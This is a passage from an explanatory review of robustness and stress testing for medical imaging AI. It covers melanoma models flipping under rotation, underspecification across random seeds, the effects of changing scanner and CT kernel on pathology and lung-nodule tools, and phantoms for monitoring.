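A model can pass a repeatability test and still be useless. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that skin cancer models that matched specialists on an ordinary accuracy test could change their answers when somebody rotated the photograph. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022, first posted as a preprint in 2020) offered the explanation that the usual way of training can produce many models with the same test score, and that which one a developer gets is partly luck.

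### Melanoma models that matched dermatologists

Young and colleagues trained four models to tell melanoma from ordinary moles, using the same type of neural network but different training images. Model A was trained on all the images, Model B only on dermoscopic ones (taken through a magnifying skin scope), Model C only on ordinary photographs, and Model D only on ordinary photographs taken in one medical centre's dermatology clinics. Each model averaged the predictions of five networks trained on different portions of the data.

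Three of the seven test sets contained hand-picked, high-quality images, and the other four came from routine practice. One of the routine sets held 101 lesions from consecutive referrals for remote diagnosis, and 14 dermatologists judged the same lesions.

The usual measure for such models is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen mole. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the standard comparisons, Model A did about as well as the average dermatologist and earlier published systems. Before the stress tests, Young and colleagues set the decision threshold for the referral set at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, where Model A caught about as many melanomas as the dermatologists did. They give Model A's results in detail and report that the other models behaved similarly.

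The clinic photographed 79 of the 101 referred lesions more than once at the same visit. For 24 of these 79 (30%), the model's decision differed between photographs. This is a harsher test than the pairs of cervical photographs in the previous section, because repeat views of a skin lesion can differ in angle and magnification. But clinics routinely take several views for remote diagnosis, so a model would encounter this variation in ordinary use.

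The researchers rotated each photograph, flipped it left to right, and altered its brightness and contrast. These changes altered the decision for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions, depending on the test set (16 of 101 in the referral set). Most scores barely moved, with a median change of 0.014, but a shift that small can change the decision for a lesion close to the threshold. The count includes every lesion whose decision changed under at least one alteration, so it would have grown if the researchers had tried more of them. It therefore overstates the chance that a single alteration, such as one rotation, changes the decision.

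The models had seen rotated, flipped, brightened and darkened images during training, so their sensitivity surprised Young and colleagues, who suggest that training can cover only some of the infinitely many ways to transform an image. They also tried averaging the predictions for several altered copies of each image, which did not improve Model A's AUROC. But AUROC is a poor measure of this remedy, because averaging can make individual decisions more consistent without changing how well a model ranks patients. Similarly, Monte Carlo dropout reduced flips in the cervical models but barely changed their accuracy.

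The study has no human flip rate to compare with the model's, because each dermatologist made only one judgement per lesion, from the one or two photographs that showed it best. Dermatologists might also change their minds between photographs, and if they did so as often as the model, its 30% flip rate would be less alarming.

**Calibration.** When a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right. Young and colleagues adjusted their models with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them into probabilities. They chose that number using validation images set aside during development. Every model was still less well calibrated on every test set than on the validation images. On the referred lesions, Model A was right 77.2% of the time, compared with the 90.7% expected from its validation results.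 Calibration worsened even when the validation and test images came from the same source, as when Model D was tested on images from its own clinics.

Doctors are more likely to follow a confident prediction, so this kind of overconfidence can do harm. The AUROC can't detect it because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every probability were twice as high as it should be, the AUROC would be the same.

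**Unfamiliar diseases.** The models were trained to classify images only as melanoma or mole. Young and colleagues tested Model A on 132 actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and 1,518 seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless, wart-like growths). When it classified these as melanoma, its confidence was about as high as for real melanomas. A second set of models, trained with the option to abstain, did so no more often on these images than on melanomas.

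The researchers built all the models themselves from standard components and did not tailor them to any clinic, so the results cannot show how a commercial product would have performed. The patients were mostly older and white, and the test sets included only lesions whose final diagnosis was melanoma or mole.

### Why one test score can fit many models

D'Amour and colleagues call the whole procedure for training and validating a model a *pipeline*. A pipeline is *underspecified* when it can produce many distinct models that do equally well on ordinary test data, which is set aside at random from the same source as the training data. The developer wants a model that detects disease in any patient and with any camera, but the pipeline only requires good scores on data like the training data.

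The paper illustrates the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Suppose each infectious person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

growth rate = β − 1/D

A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and another with β = 0.4 and D = 10 both grow at 0.3 per day, so fitting a curve to the first few weeks of data cannot distinguish them. At the peak, however, about 23% of the population has the first disease at the same time, compared with about 40% for the second. A forecaster could fit the early data perfectly with either pair of values and be unable to tell from the fit that the forecast of the peak was a guess.

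Two image models can score well on the same test while relying on different features. Suppose that in the training photographs, eyes with diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) usually show both tiny bleeds and yellow deposits. One network might rely mainly on the bleeds and another on the deposits. If a new camera blurs the bleeds, only the network that relies on them would fail.

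### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests by what the tester compares:

- A **stratified** test splits the test data into groups and measures performance in each one. An example is the accuracy of a skin-condition model for each skin type.
- A **shifted** test measures performance on new data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training.
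- A **contrastive** test alters an individual case and checks whether the output changes when it should not. The tester might change the recorded time of a patient's blood tests and see whether the predicted risk of kidney injury moves.

Stratified and shifted tests measure accuracy, so they need a reference standard, and they usually compare different patients. A contrastive test compares a model's output for each patient with its output for an altered version of the same patient, so it needs no reference standard, just like a repeatability test. Of the three, the contrastive test comes closest to showing which feature a model relies on. Young and colleagues' rotations were a contrastive test, and five of their seven test sets were shifted tests because those images came from different settings than the training data.

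### Retraining with only the random seed changed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training it affects things like a network's starting values and the order of the training images, which have nothing to do with medicine. If two models differ only in their seeds, any difference in behaviour must come from something that the pipeline left open. The procedure has four steps:

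1. Train the same network on the same data several times, with a new seed each time.
2. Confirm that the resulting models score about the same on ordinary test data.
3. Put each model through the stress test.
4. Compare the spread of scores between models on the stress test with the spread on the ordinary test.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on everyday photographs. The copies had practically equal accuracy on the standard test images. On some sets of deliberately degraded images, such as blurred or pixelated ones, the variation in accuracy between copies was orders of magnitude larger.

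The researchers tested models that detect diabetic retinopathy on retinal photographs from four types of camera that were in the training data and a fifth that was not. The models' AUROCs varied more on the fifth camera than their ordinary test scores would have suggested. Two models that differed only in their random seeds had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic using the fifth camera could therefore have received a model with fairly trustworthy probabilities or one with misleading probabilities, and the developer's own test results would have looked the same.

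**Skin types.** The second set of models identified common skin conditions from photographs. Overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy within particular skin types varied. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plain-language account of the work, adds that trained laypeople estimated the skin types from old photographs, so some of the labels may be wrong. Such errors mix people with different skin types in the same group, which makes a real difference between the types harder to find.

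**Kidney injury.** The third experiment used models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. These records contain physiological signals, such as the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. They also contain operational signals, such as when staff took blood and which tests they ordered. Operational signals can be good predictors, because a blood test in the middle of the night often means that staff were worried about the patient. But if a hospital moves its routine blood tests from early morning to lunchtime, these signals change even though patients' kidney function has not.

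D'Amour and colleagues altered the recorded times and the mix of laboratory tests in patients' records and reran the models. Some decisions flipped, and which ones depended on the random seed. Models with similar scores on ordinary tests had learned to rely on operational signals to different degrees. The time shift is the cleaner alteration, because changing which laboratory tests appear in a record can also remove real information about the patient, which might change a sensible doctor's mind too.

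A hospital normally uses one fixed model, so its patients don't encounter the variation between seeds directly. That variation matters when the developer retrains the model. The updated version can have the same reported AUROC as the old one and still behave differently on the hospital's own camera, even if nobody made a mistake.

### How strong the argument is

Laid out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

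1. One pipeline can return many models with practically equal scores on ordinary test data.
2. Those models rely on different features of the data.
3. After deployment some of those features change, and the models then behave differently.
4. So an ordinary test score cannot tell a hospital how its particular model will behave, and somebody has to test that behaviour directly.

There is strong evidence that the models score equally on ordinary tests, and any developer can check this by retraining. Showing that they rely on different features is harder. Differences in accuracy on a new camera suggest that they do, but don't identify the features. The best medical evidence is therefore the kidney experiment, where the researchers changed specific inputs and the models responded differently from one another.

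Small test groups are the most serious threat to this reasoning. Suppose two models are equally good, but on 6% of images one is right and the other is wrong. With 10,000 test images, chance alone gives the difference in their accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.06/10,000), or about 0.24 percentage points. In a subgroup of 100 images where neither model has any special weakness, it is √(0.06/100), or about 2.4 points. A tester who finds that models trained with different random seeds differ in accuracy on a rare skin type should therefore check how much they differ on random groups of the same size.

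D'Amour and colleagues' charts can also exaggerate the differences between models, because they measure deviations in multiples of the spread on the ordinary test. When that spread is tiny, a model can be many multiples from the average and still differ by an amount that no patient would notice. The multiples are good evidence that the pipeline doesn't fully determine how a model behaves under stress, but a hospital would need the change in AUROC or in missed cases to know whether to worry.

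If every seed fails equally on a new camera, the cause is a gap in the training data rather than underspecification, and choosing a different seed won't help. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, a structural mismatch between training and use. The flips Young and colleagues found could have either cause, because the team never varied the seed alone. But Model A was already an average of five networks, which should have removed some of the accidental differences between them. This suggests that at least part of the weakness was common to all five.

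The argument also matters much less in practice where deployment closely resembles the test, or where the developer has already tested on other hospitals' data. D'Amour and Heller describe the retinal and skin models as research pipelines, validated only on randomly held-out data. The experiments show that a good score on an ordinary test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but they provide little evidence of how often approved products have this problem.

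### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

The gaps have narrowed most for simple changes to an image, which foundation models (large image models pre-trained on huge collections) often tolerate well. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Histopathology Foundation Models for Kidney Digital Pathology Images* (2026) tested whether such models could match an altered microscope image to its original. Most were almost perfect after colour changes, geometric changes such as rotation, and local warping. After added noise, their accuracy ranged from 25% to 87%. But matching copies is easier than keeping a diagnosis steady, because an altered image can stay closer to its original than to any other image and still cross a diagnostic threshold.

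In *MedProbCLIP* (2026), which compares models that match chest X-rays to written reports, every model got worse as the X-rays were rotated further. *FOSSIL* (2025) tested a model for diagnosing mpox from skin photographs under compression, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. With standard training, its AUC (another name for the AUROC) stayed high while its accuracy fell. This happens when altered images push all the scores up or down together, which preserves their ranking but leaves the old threshold in the wrong place. A new training method kept both measures high, with an accuracy of about 95% on compressed images. Good results on simple image changes are weak evidence that a model will work on new equipment, because such changes can understate the effect of a real change of scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) addresses this problem.

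A real change of camera still causes large failures, but only in some tasks. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, used a retinal foundation model to turn photographs into numerical features, trained simple classifiers on features from Canon images, and tested them on Nikon images. The data came from 8,524 patients in Brazil. For each task, the table shows the classifier that did best on Canon validation images. It reports weighted kappa for diabetic retinopathy staging and AUROC for the other tasks.

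| Task | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Staging diabetic retinopathy | 0.692 | 0.527 |

A developer who tested only the detection of diabetic retinopathy would have concluded that the camera made no difference. The camera may not fully explain the other drops, because each camera photographed different patients, and 18.6% of the Nikon images were of inadequate quality, compared with 8.8% of the Canon images. A 2025 review, *From Retinal Pixels to Patients*, notes that retinal datasets also differ in patients and grading rules, and either difference can lower a score.

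Tang's full results for staging suggest that the choice of classifier matters more than the camera, although Tang concludes the opposite. The gradient boosting classifier had the best Canon score, a kappa of 0.692, but fell to 0.527 on the Nikon. A support vector machine, another standard type of classifier, scored 0.662 on the Canon and 0.716 on the Nikon. The confidence intervals are too wide to separate the two Canon scores. The support vector machine did better on the Nikon than on the Canon at all four image resolutions, while gradient boosting did worse at all four. D'Amour and colleagues described a very similar pattern, in which two models that look equal on familiar images behave quite differently on a new camera, but Tang's classifiers differed by design and not only by seed.

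*CAMEO* (2026) uses a contrastive test that places the same skin lesion on backgrounds of different skin tones. The regions that influenced an ordinary model's prediction shifted from the lesion to the background, but they stayed on the lesion in a model trained with such swaps. This training improved performance only modestly. In a comparison of earlier versions, the one trained on swapped backgrounds scored 0.810 on the swapped test images, and two others scored 0.792. That gap is 1.8 points, and the paper treats all three versions as matching on ordinary images, where their scores are within 2 points of each other.

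*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports that models often gave the same answer after the lesion was erased, even though the correct answer had changed. The researchers also trained their own model three times with different random seeds. All three versions scored between 0.726 and 0.744 on the main measure, higher than every reference model, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the second version reported lesions in lesion-free images more often than Gemini did, and it recognised 79.7% of chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, compared with 75.0% for the other two.

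The timing problem persists in health records. Hospitals often finalise diagnosis codes after a patient leaves, and a database may then date them to an earlier point in the stay. *EHR2Trace* (2026) shows how this affects models that predict an outcome affecting 3.2% of patients. Guessing would score about 0.03 on the measure used, the area under the precision-recall curve. A model trained on backdated diagnoses scored 0.654 when the diagnoses in the test records were also backdated, but 0.071 when the test used only information available at the time. A model trained on properly timed records scored 0.222 on the second test. Unlike in the kidney experiment, the fault is in the data, so retraining with another seed would not fix it.

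Retraining with several seeds has become more common, but often only as a check on the overall score. *ICare-DT* (2026) retrained part of an intensive-care model with five seeds, and in one set of results the AUROC stayed between 0.817 and 0.818. This suggests that average performance is stable, but it completes only the second step of D'Amour and colleagues' procedure. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) found that some models vary more across seeds than others. With the original seed, the chest X-ray models RadJEPA and CheXWorld both scored 0.616. Over three new seeds, RadJEPA's score hardly changed while CheXWorld's average fell to 0.579, so the original tie was due to chance.

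Some developers still train their model only once. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) used a single seed, describes its result as one sample from a range of possible outcomes, and recommends using at least five seeds. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that even fixing the seed did not make training runs identical. It omits significance tests for its single-seed results because a p-value from one run reflects variation between images, not between runs.

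Models with similar overall scores can give the same patient very different risk estimates. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) compared 27 models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They were logistic regressions, which are much simpler than neural networks, and their AUROCs averaged 0.91, with a range of 0.85 to 0.93. The middle 95% of the 27 estimates for each patient spanned 14 percentage points on average, and 53 for one patient. Some of that spread arises because some models were less accurate than others. A developer who has already retrained a model with five seeds could report the same kind of range for every test patient without collecting more data.

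## The same slide or scan on different equipment

Tang's comparison of Canon and Nikon retinal photographs could not fully separate the effect of the camera from differences between patients, because each camera had photographed different people. A matched design avoids this problem by imaging the same specimen or patient on every machine. If a model then grades a piece of tissue 2 on one scanner and 3 on another, the difference cannot come from the tissue.

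Since an output is the sum of the patient's true level, a condition effect and repeat error, subtracting scanner B's output from scanner A's for the same patient removes the true level:

difference = (effect of A − effect of B) + (repeat error on A − repeat error on B)

If the two scanners are in different hospitals and are used for different patients, the gap in the model's results also includes the effects of the different patient groups and of any differences in how the two laboratories cut and stain tissue.

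Matching also greatly reduces the number of patients needed. Take a model whose repeat error has a variance of 7.2, as in the five-patient example, and patients whose true levels have a standard deviation of 15. If 50 patients go through both machines, the standard error of the average difference is √(2 × 7.2/50), or 0.54 points. With 50 patients on one machine and 50 different patients on the other, it is √(2 × 232.2/50), or 3.05 points. The unmatched study would need about 1,600 patients per machine to be as precise. (This assumes that the scanner shifts every patient's score by the same amount.)

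Glass slides suit this design because a laboratory can scan the same slide on any number of machines. *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (Wilm, 2023) used skin tumours from dogs and found that networks for outlining tissue did considerably worse on scanners they had not been trained on. Scanning the same patient on several machines is harder. Bos and colleagues could scan volunteers on three MRI machines in an afternoon, but a second CT scan means more radiation, and an ultrasound image depends on the operator's hand as well as the machine.

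### Prostate biopsies on three scanners

In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 339 biopsy slides from 185 patients in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. They mainly wanted to know whether models trained on Scandinavian tissue would work in the Middle East, but they also scanned every slide on a Hamamatsu NanoZoomer, a Leica Aperio and a Grundium Ocus40. The Grundium is a cheap, compact scanner that a laboratory without digital equipment could use to try out AI.

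One model was task-specific, meaning its developers had trained the whole network to grade prostate cancer. The other two used pathology foundation models, UNI and Virchow2, to turn patches of tissue into numerical features, and a smaller network graded the cancer from those features. All three learned to grade from 51,247 slide images from Sweden and Norway. Each model produced a Gleason score, which describes how abnormal the tumour's growth patterns look, and converted it to an ISUP grade from 1 to 5, with 0 for benign tissue.

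The table shows the average quadratically weighted kappa across the three pairs of scanners.

| Model | ISUP grade | Gleason score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 0.956 | 0.941 |
| Virchow2 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| UNI | 0.905 | 0.872 |

Most slides got the same ISUP grade on all three scanners, and most of the differences were one step, such as from 2 to 3. On the 59 slides that three pathologists all graded, the average kappa between them was 0.799, so changing the scanner probably affects a grade less than changing the pathologist does.

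But many grades could still have changed between scanners at these kappas. If the task-specific model's grades were distributed like the first pathologist's, a kappa of 0.956 would mean that the squared grade differences between a pair of scanners add up to about 104. That could be 104 slides (31%) moving by one grade each, or four slides moving from benign to grade 5 and another four moving by one grade. UNI's kappa of 0.905 would correspond to a total of about 225. If fewer than half of its grades changed, some must have moved by more than one grade. Muhammad Ali and colleagues show every slide's grades in a heatmap but do not give a flip rate.

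The kappas are also higher because nearly half of the slides (164) were benign, and telling benign tissue from cancer is easier than grading cancer. The task-specific model's agreement with the first pathologist was 0.869 on all slides and 0.640 on the cancers alone. Agreement between scanners would probably fall too without the benign slides, though perhaps by less.

**When one step matters.** Muhammad Ali and colleagues describe one-step shifts as less consequential than larger ones. That is a fair generalisation, but the consequences depend on which step it is:

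- Benign to grade 1 turns a healthy man into a cancer patient.
- Grade 1 to 2 can end active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer instead of treating it. Most men with grade 1 can choose surveillance, but only some with grade 2.
- Grade 2 to 3 often moves a man from the favourable to the unfavourable half of the intermediate-risk group, where doctors are more likely to add hormone treatment to radiotherapy.
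- Grade 3 to 4 usually puts him in the high-risk group, with longer hormone treatment.
- Grade 4 to 5 tends to change the plan least, because both are already high-risk.

Doctors also consider the PSA blood test, the stage of the tumour and how much of the biopsy contains cancer, so no single step determines the treatment. Weighted kappa penalises all five steps equally. The study also provides little evidence about the step from grade 1 to grade 2, because the first pathologist graded only seven of the 339 slides as 1.

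Two features of the study probably made the results steadier than a hospital should expect. Each "model" was ten networks that decided the final grade by majority vote, and staff rescanned slides by hand when the automatic focus failed. The dataset also has only one image per slide per scanner (1,017 in all), so we cannot tell how much of the remaining disagreement would have occurred if the same machine had scanned the slide twice.

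A matched design also misses any problem in the slide itself. Both main pathologists graded one slide as Gleason 4+4, an aggressive cancer, but all three models classified it as benign. A third pathologist described the tissue as thickly cut and badly overstained. Every scanner photographs the same overstained tissue, so a model could make this mistake on the images from all three scanners and still get perfect agreement. Staining therefore needs a separate test. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) propose simulating changes in the standard purple and pink dyes towards measured targets, so that a tester can link a drop in performance to a particular property of the stain.

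### The same breast slides on five scanners

A larger study, *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), was less reassuring. The team scanned the same 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines and compared 14 feature-extraction networks, nearly all pathology foundation models. For each network, they trained small classifiers on a public collection of breast cancer slides to predict tumour grade and the status of three receptors that guide treatment.

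The AUROCs were broadly similar across the five scanners, but the decisions differed. The researchers treated each scanner as a rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task. The predicted probabilities also shifted systematically between scanners, so a fixed threshold can give different decisions even when the AUROC stays similar.

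Two of the five scanners were the same Hamamatsu model, and the predictions from their scans were almost identical in the examples shown. The disagreement between different makes therefore came mostly from the equipment, not from scanning the slide again. The foundation model Virchow was a partial exception, because its features differed slightly even between the two Hamamatsu scanners.

The constant-model problem also appeared in this study. The features of a network trained on everyday photographs changed least between scanners, but the network gave all the slides similar features, so this stability was not evidence of robustness. A matching test revealed the problem. The test takes a slide scanned on one machine, finds the most similar slide from another machine, and checks whether both are scans of the same piece of glass. The everyday-photograph network scored near the bottom. Between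 the most different pair of scanners, the foundation model CONCHv1.5 found the right slide 81.8% of the time, while another foundation model, Phikon-v2, found it 25.8% of the time.

This study and the prostate study both used UNI, Virchow2 and the Grundium Ocus40 scanner, yet the prostate grades looked much steadier. This is partly because Fleiss' kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement, while quadratic weighting penalizes it only slightly. The prostate graders also had at least 60 times as many training slides and voted in groups of ten, while Thiringer and colleagues scored each classifier separately. Some of the tasks in Thiringer's study, such as predicting receptor status from an ordinary stain, are also harder. A hospital therefore cannot tell how steady a product will be from the foundation model it uses.

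In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) show how much a misplaced threshold can reduce a model's performance. They trained small networks to recognise dividing cells in breast cancer, each time leaving out one of three scanners. On one unseen scanner, a network labelled 21% of the candidate cells as dividing, when the true share was 35%. Adding a single constant to each network's raw scores raised the average F1 (a measure that combines missed cells and false alarms) from 0.725 to 0.762. They chose the constant by comparing the network with a large foundation model on unlabelled images, which worked as well as choosing a threshold using the correct answers for the new scanner. But each scanner had its own 50 cases, so differences between the tumours may explain some of the shift.

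### Features that reveal the hospital

Scanners are one part of a hospital's signature, along with the way its laboratory cuts and stains tissue. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten foundation models encode that signature. They used 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, and calculated:

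robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

An index above 1 means the features group patches more by cancer type than by centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could predict the centre from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, from an overlapping team, gave similar results. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD announced its publication in June 2026. Across 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres, the models' features could be used to identify which centre a slide came from with 88–98% accuracy, and no model was fully robust.

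A model can pick up which hospital an image came from without harm if the classifier ignores that information. But when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, the classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut to the answer. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. On ordinary test data from the same hospitals, this shortcut would improve the model's score.

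These studies compare hospitals, so they cannot show how much of the signature comes from the scanner. The matched studies, including Thiringer and colleagues, show that the scanner alone has an effect. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), another matched study, tested foundation models on lung cancer specimens that each went through six scanners, and found scanner bias when predicting a gene mutation. However, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, which ran controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft tissue tumours, reports encouraging robustness for several foundation models, particularly after the researchers added a few slides with varied stains to the training data.

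Developers can reduce these signatures by training on matched images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a dataset with 46 types of human tissue, 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. The training adjusts a network to produce similar features for the same spot of tissue across scanners and stains, and different features for different spots. Without the second requirement, the network could meet the first by producing the same features for every spot.

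The researchers adapted seven foundation models. Scores on PathoROB's version of the index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The researchers had used the same index to decide when to stop training, so these gains may slightly overstate the improvement. In a separate test, the models had to find a matching spot among 256 candidates, using scanners or stains absent from training. Accuracy rose to at least 99% across scanners and to 88–93% across stains. A section of tissue is normally stained only once, so each staining protocol needed a neighbouring slice with slightly different cells. Some of the remaining errors may come from those cells rather than the stain.

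Several of the adapted models became less well calibrated, which is a serious drawback when shifts in predicted probabilities are a large part of the problem. Another method leaves the foundation model unchanged and corrects its features afterwards. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, learned the correction from pairs of rescanned slides, but it reduced the distance between two scanners' features by only 16–39%.

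### A CT scan reconstructed twice

A CT scanner records how X-rays pass through the body from many angles, and a computer reconstructs images from these raw data. One of the settings is the *reconstruction kernel*, a filter that determines how sharp the image looks. A soft kernel reduces *noise*, the random speckle in the image, but blurs edges, while a sharp kernel keeps the edges and more of the noise. Lowering the radiation dose increases noise.

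A hospital can reconstruct the same raw CT data with two kernels, which allows a very strict matched test without scanning anyone again. The patient has not moved or breathed differently between the two images, so the test also avoids the usual error between repeat scans.

Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, ran a lung-nodule detector on such pairs from a large American screening trial. The detector marks nodules (small spots that are occasionally cancer), measures their diameter and gives a confidence score. For the 155 nodules it found with both kernels, the measured diameter changed by an average of 0.27 mm, ignoring direction. Eight of these measurements (5.2%) crossed 6 or 8 mm, the size limits in the Fleischner Society's guidelines on follow-up scans. Some rose past a limit and others fell below one, so a change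 of kernel could lead to an unnecessary scan for one patient and a missed scan for another.

An average of 0.27 mm is small. Soliman puts the ordinary variation between two scans of a nodule at 0.41 mm. As with repeat error, the kernel matters mainly for nodules close to a limit. In a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, which counted a crossing only if the diameter changed by more than 0.41 mm, the results were:

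| Size of nodule | Crossed a limit when the kernel changed |
|---|---|
| 3–6 mm | 5.9% |
| 6–10 mm | 12% (95% confidence interval 6–19%) |
| over 10 mm | 0% |

The detector's confidence did not differ significantly between kernels (p = 0.22), and Soliman concludes that the kernel affects measurement but not detection. The real pairs are weak evidence that detection is unaffected, because the analysis excludes any nodule that the detector missed with either kernel.

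The evidence on noise comes from simulation. Soliman altered the dose, kernel or slice thickness, one at a time, in about 180 cases from another public CT collection. Extra noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect the measured diameter. The simulated kernel changed the diameter but not the confidence. Both contrasts were very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 5.9 × 10⁻³² for confidence and 8.6 × 10⁻¹³ for diameter), but p-values do not measure how much either effect would matter to a patient.

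"Noise disturbs detection" therefore means that the detector became less sure of small nodules, though it rarely missed one outright. Lower confidence is a reasonable warning sign, because a nodule whose score falls far enough will drop below the reporting threshold. But the study does not show that nodules would go unreported at the doses hospitals use.

Simulations can exaggerate some effects of a scanner change and understate others. The simulated kernel changed diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real kernels did, but the real kernels changed one measure of fine image texture about eight times as much as the simulated one did. Making the simulated kernel stronger or weaker could not fix both errors, which is one reason researchers have started using AI to generate more realistic scanner changes.

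### What the metadata misses

Every CT image has a header with details such as the scanner's make and the name of the kernel. Soliman argues that a hospital cannot rely on these headers alone to check whether its scans still resemble those on which it tested its AI, because two quite different reconstructions can have the same label. In one set of test scans, the kernel was listed as "STANDARD" both for filtered back-projection, an older reconstruction method, and for a newer iterative method that reduces noise.

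As an alternative, Soliman measured four properties of the pixels: noise, edge sharpness, the balance of fine and coarse detail, and how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other. This "fingerprint" distinguished two reconstructions with an AUROC of about 0.95 on patients' scans and 0.995 on the test scans.

The study shows that images can change while the kernel field stays the same, but the case against metadata is narrower than the paper suggests. The clear example of identical labels comes from test scans of a manufactured object. The patients' scans used kernels called B30f and B80f, which a header recording those names would distinguish. The paper also compares the fingerprint with only one header field, although a header can contain many others, including the dose settings and software version.

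This matters for the monitoring programmes that American radiology is now setting up. According to Soliman, the American College of Radiology approved a practice parameter in May 2026 that recommends testing AI locally before use, watching for drift afterwards, and deciding in advance when to stop using a tool. The College's Assess-AI registry compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports and collects metadata for context.

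Suppose a software update changes how a hospital's scanner reconstructs images but leaves the label the same. If the AI starts to disagree with radiologists more often, the registry can detect that, but it can't show whether the cause was the update or a change in the mix of patients. The hospital might retrain or withdraw a model when it only needed to restore a setting. A smaller effect could go unnoticed, because the AI and the radiologist would still agree that a nodule is present even if the reconstruction kernel increased its measured size from 5.9 to 6.2 mm.

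A programme that relies on metadata therefore also needs to check the images themselves, and a fingerprint like this one takes little computation. But Soliman tested only one detector and did not show that a change in the fingerprint predicts errors in the detector's measurements, so the fingerprint is not ready to serve as an alarm. In a further experiment, a classifier trained on scanners from three manufacturers recognised soft and sharp kernels on a fourth manufacturer's scanners almost as well as on those from the original three. This suggests hospitals might not need a separate check for every make, but the classifier used the detector's internal features instead of the four pixel measurements.

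### Phantoms

The object in those test scans was a phantom, a manufactured object with known dimensions and materials. Some phantoms are plain cylinders with inserts of different densities, and others imitate a chest with artificial nodules. A phantom does not move or change size, and radiation does not harm it, so a hospital can scan it every week for years or send it to 20 sites. Because its dimensions are known, phantom scans also reveal constant bias, such as an AI tool measuring an 8 mm sphere as 8.5 mm every time. Ye and colleagues showed that test-retest data cannot detect this kind of bias.

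The result may still not carry over to patients. A phantom's smooth surfaces and uniform materials are easier to measure than a nodule with ragged edges next to a blood vessel. Many modern reconstruction methods make this worse because they smooth an image by different amounts depending on what is in it, so they can treat plain plastic and lung tissue differently. A phantom also leaves out breathing and most of the variation in body size, both of which affect a patient's scan.

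A network trained on patient scans has probably never seen a phantom, and it may behave erratically on unfamiliar images, as the skin cancer models' confidence on unfamiliar diseases showed. It might miss every artificial nodule but work well on people, or find them all and work poorly on people.

A correct phantom result can still lead to the wrong adjustment for patients. Suppose a phantom's sphere measures 0.3 mm larger on a new scanner, and the hospital subtracts 0.3 mm from every patient's nodule measurement. If the new scanner enlarges solid nodules by 0.5 mm and leaves faint ones unchanged, the correction makes faint nodules measure 0.3 mm too small. A phantom with one kind of nodule cannot reveal this difference, which Ye and colleagues model as an interaction between patient and condition.

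Soliman used the phantom to test the fingerprint and did not run the nodule detector on it. The near-perfect 0.995 therefore shows that a change of reconstruction can be detected from the pixels in a simple object, but it is not evidence about nodule measurements. Phantoms are best for showing that a scanner has changed. To see how the change affects an AI tool's measurements, a hospital can take the raw data from a few dozen recent patients, reconstruct the scans with the old and new settings, and run the tool on both versions.

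## Simulating a change of scanner with generated images

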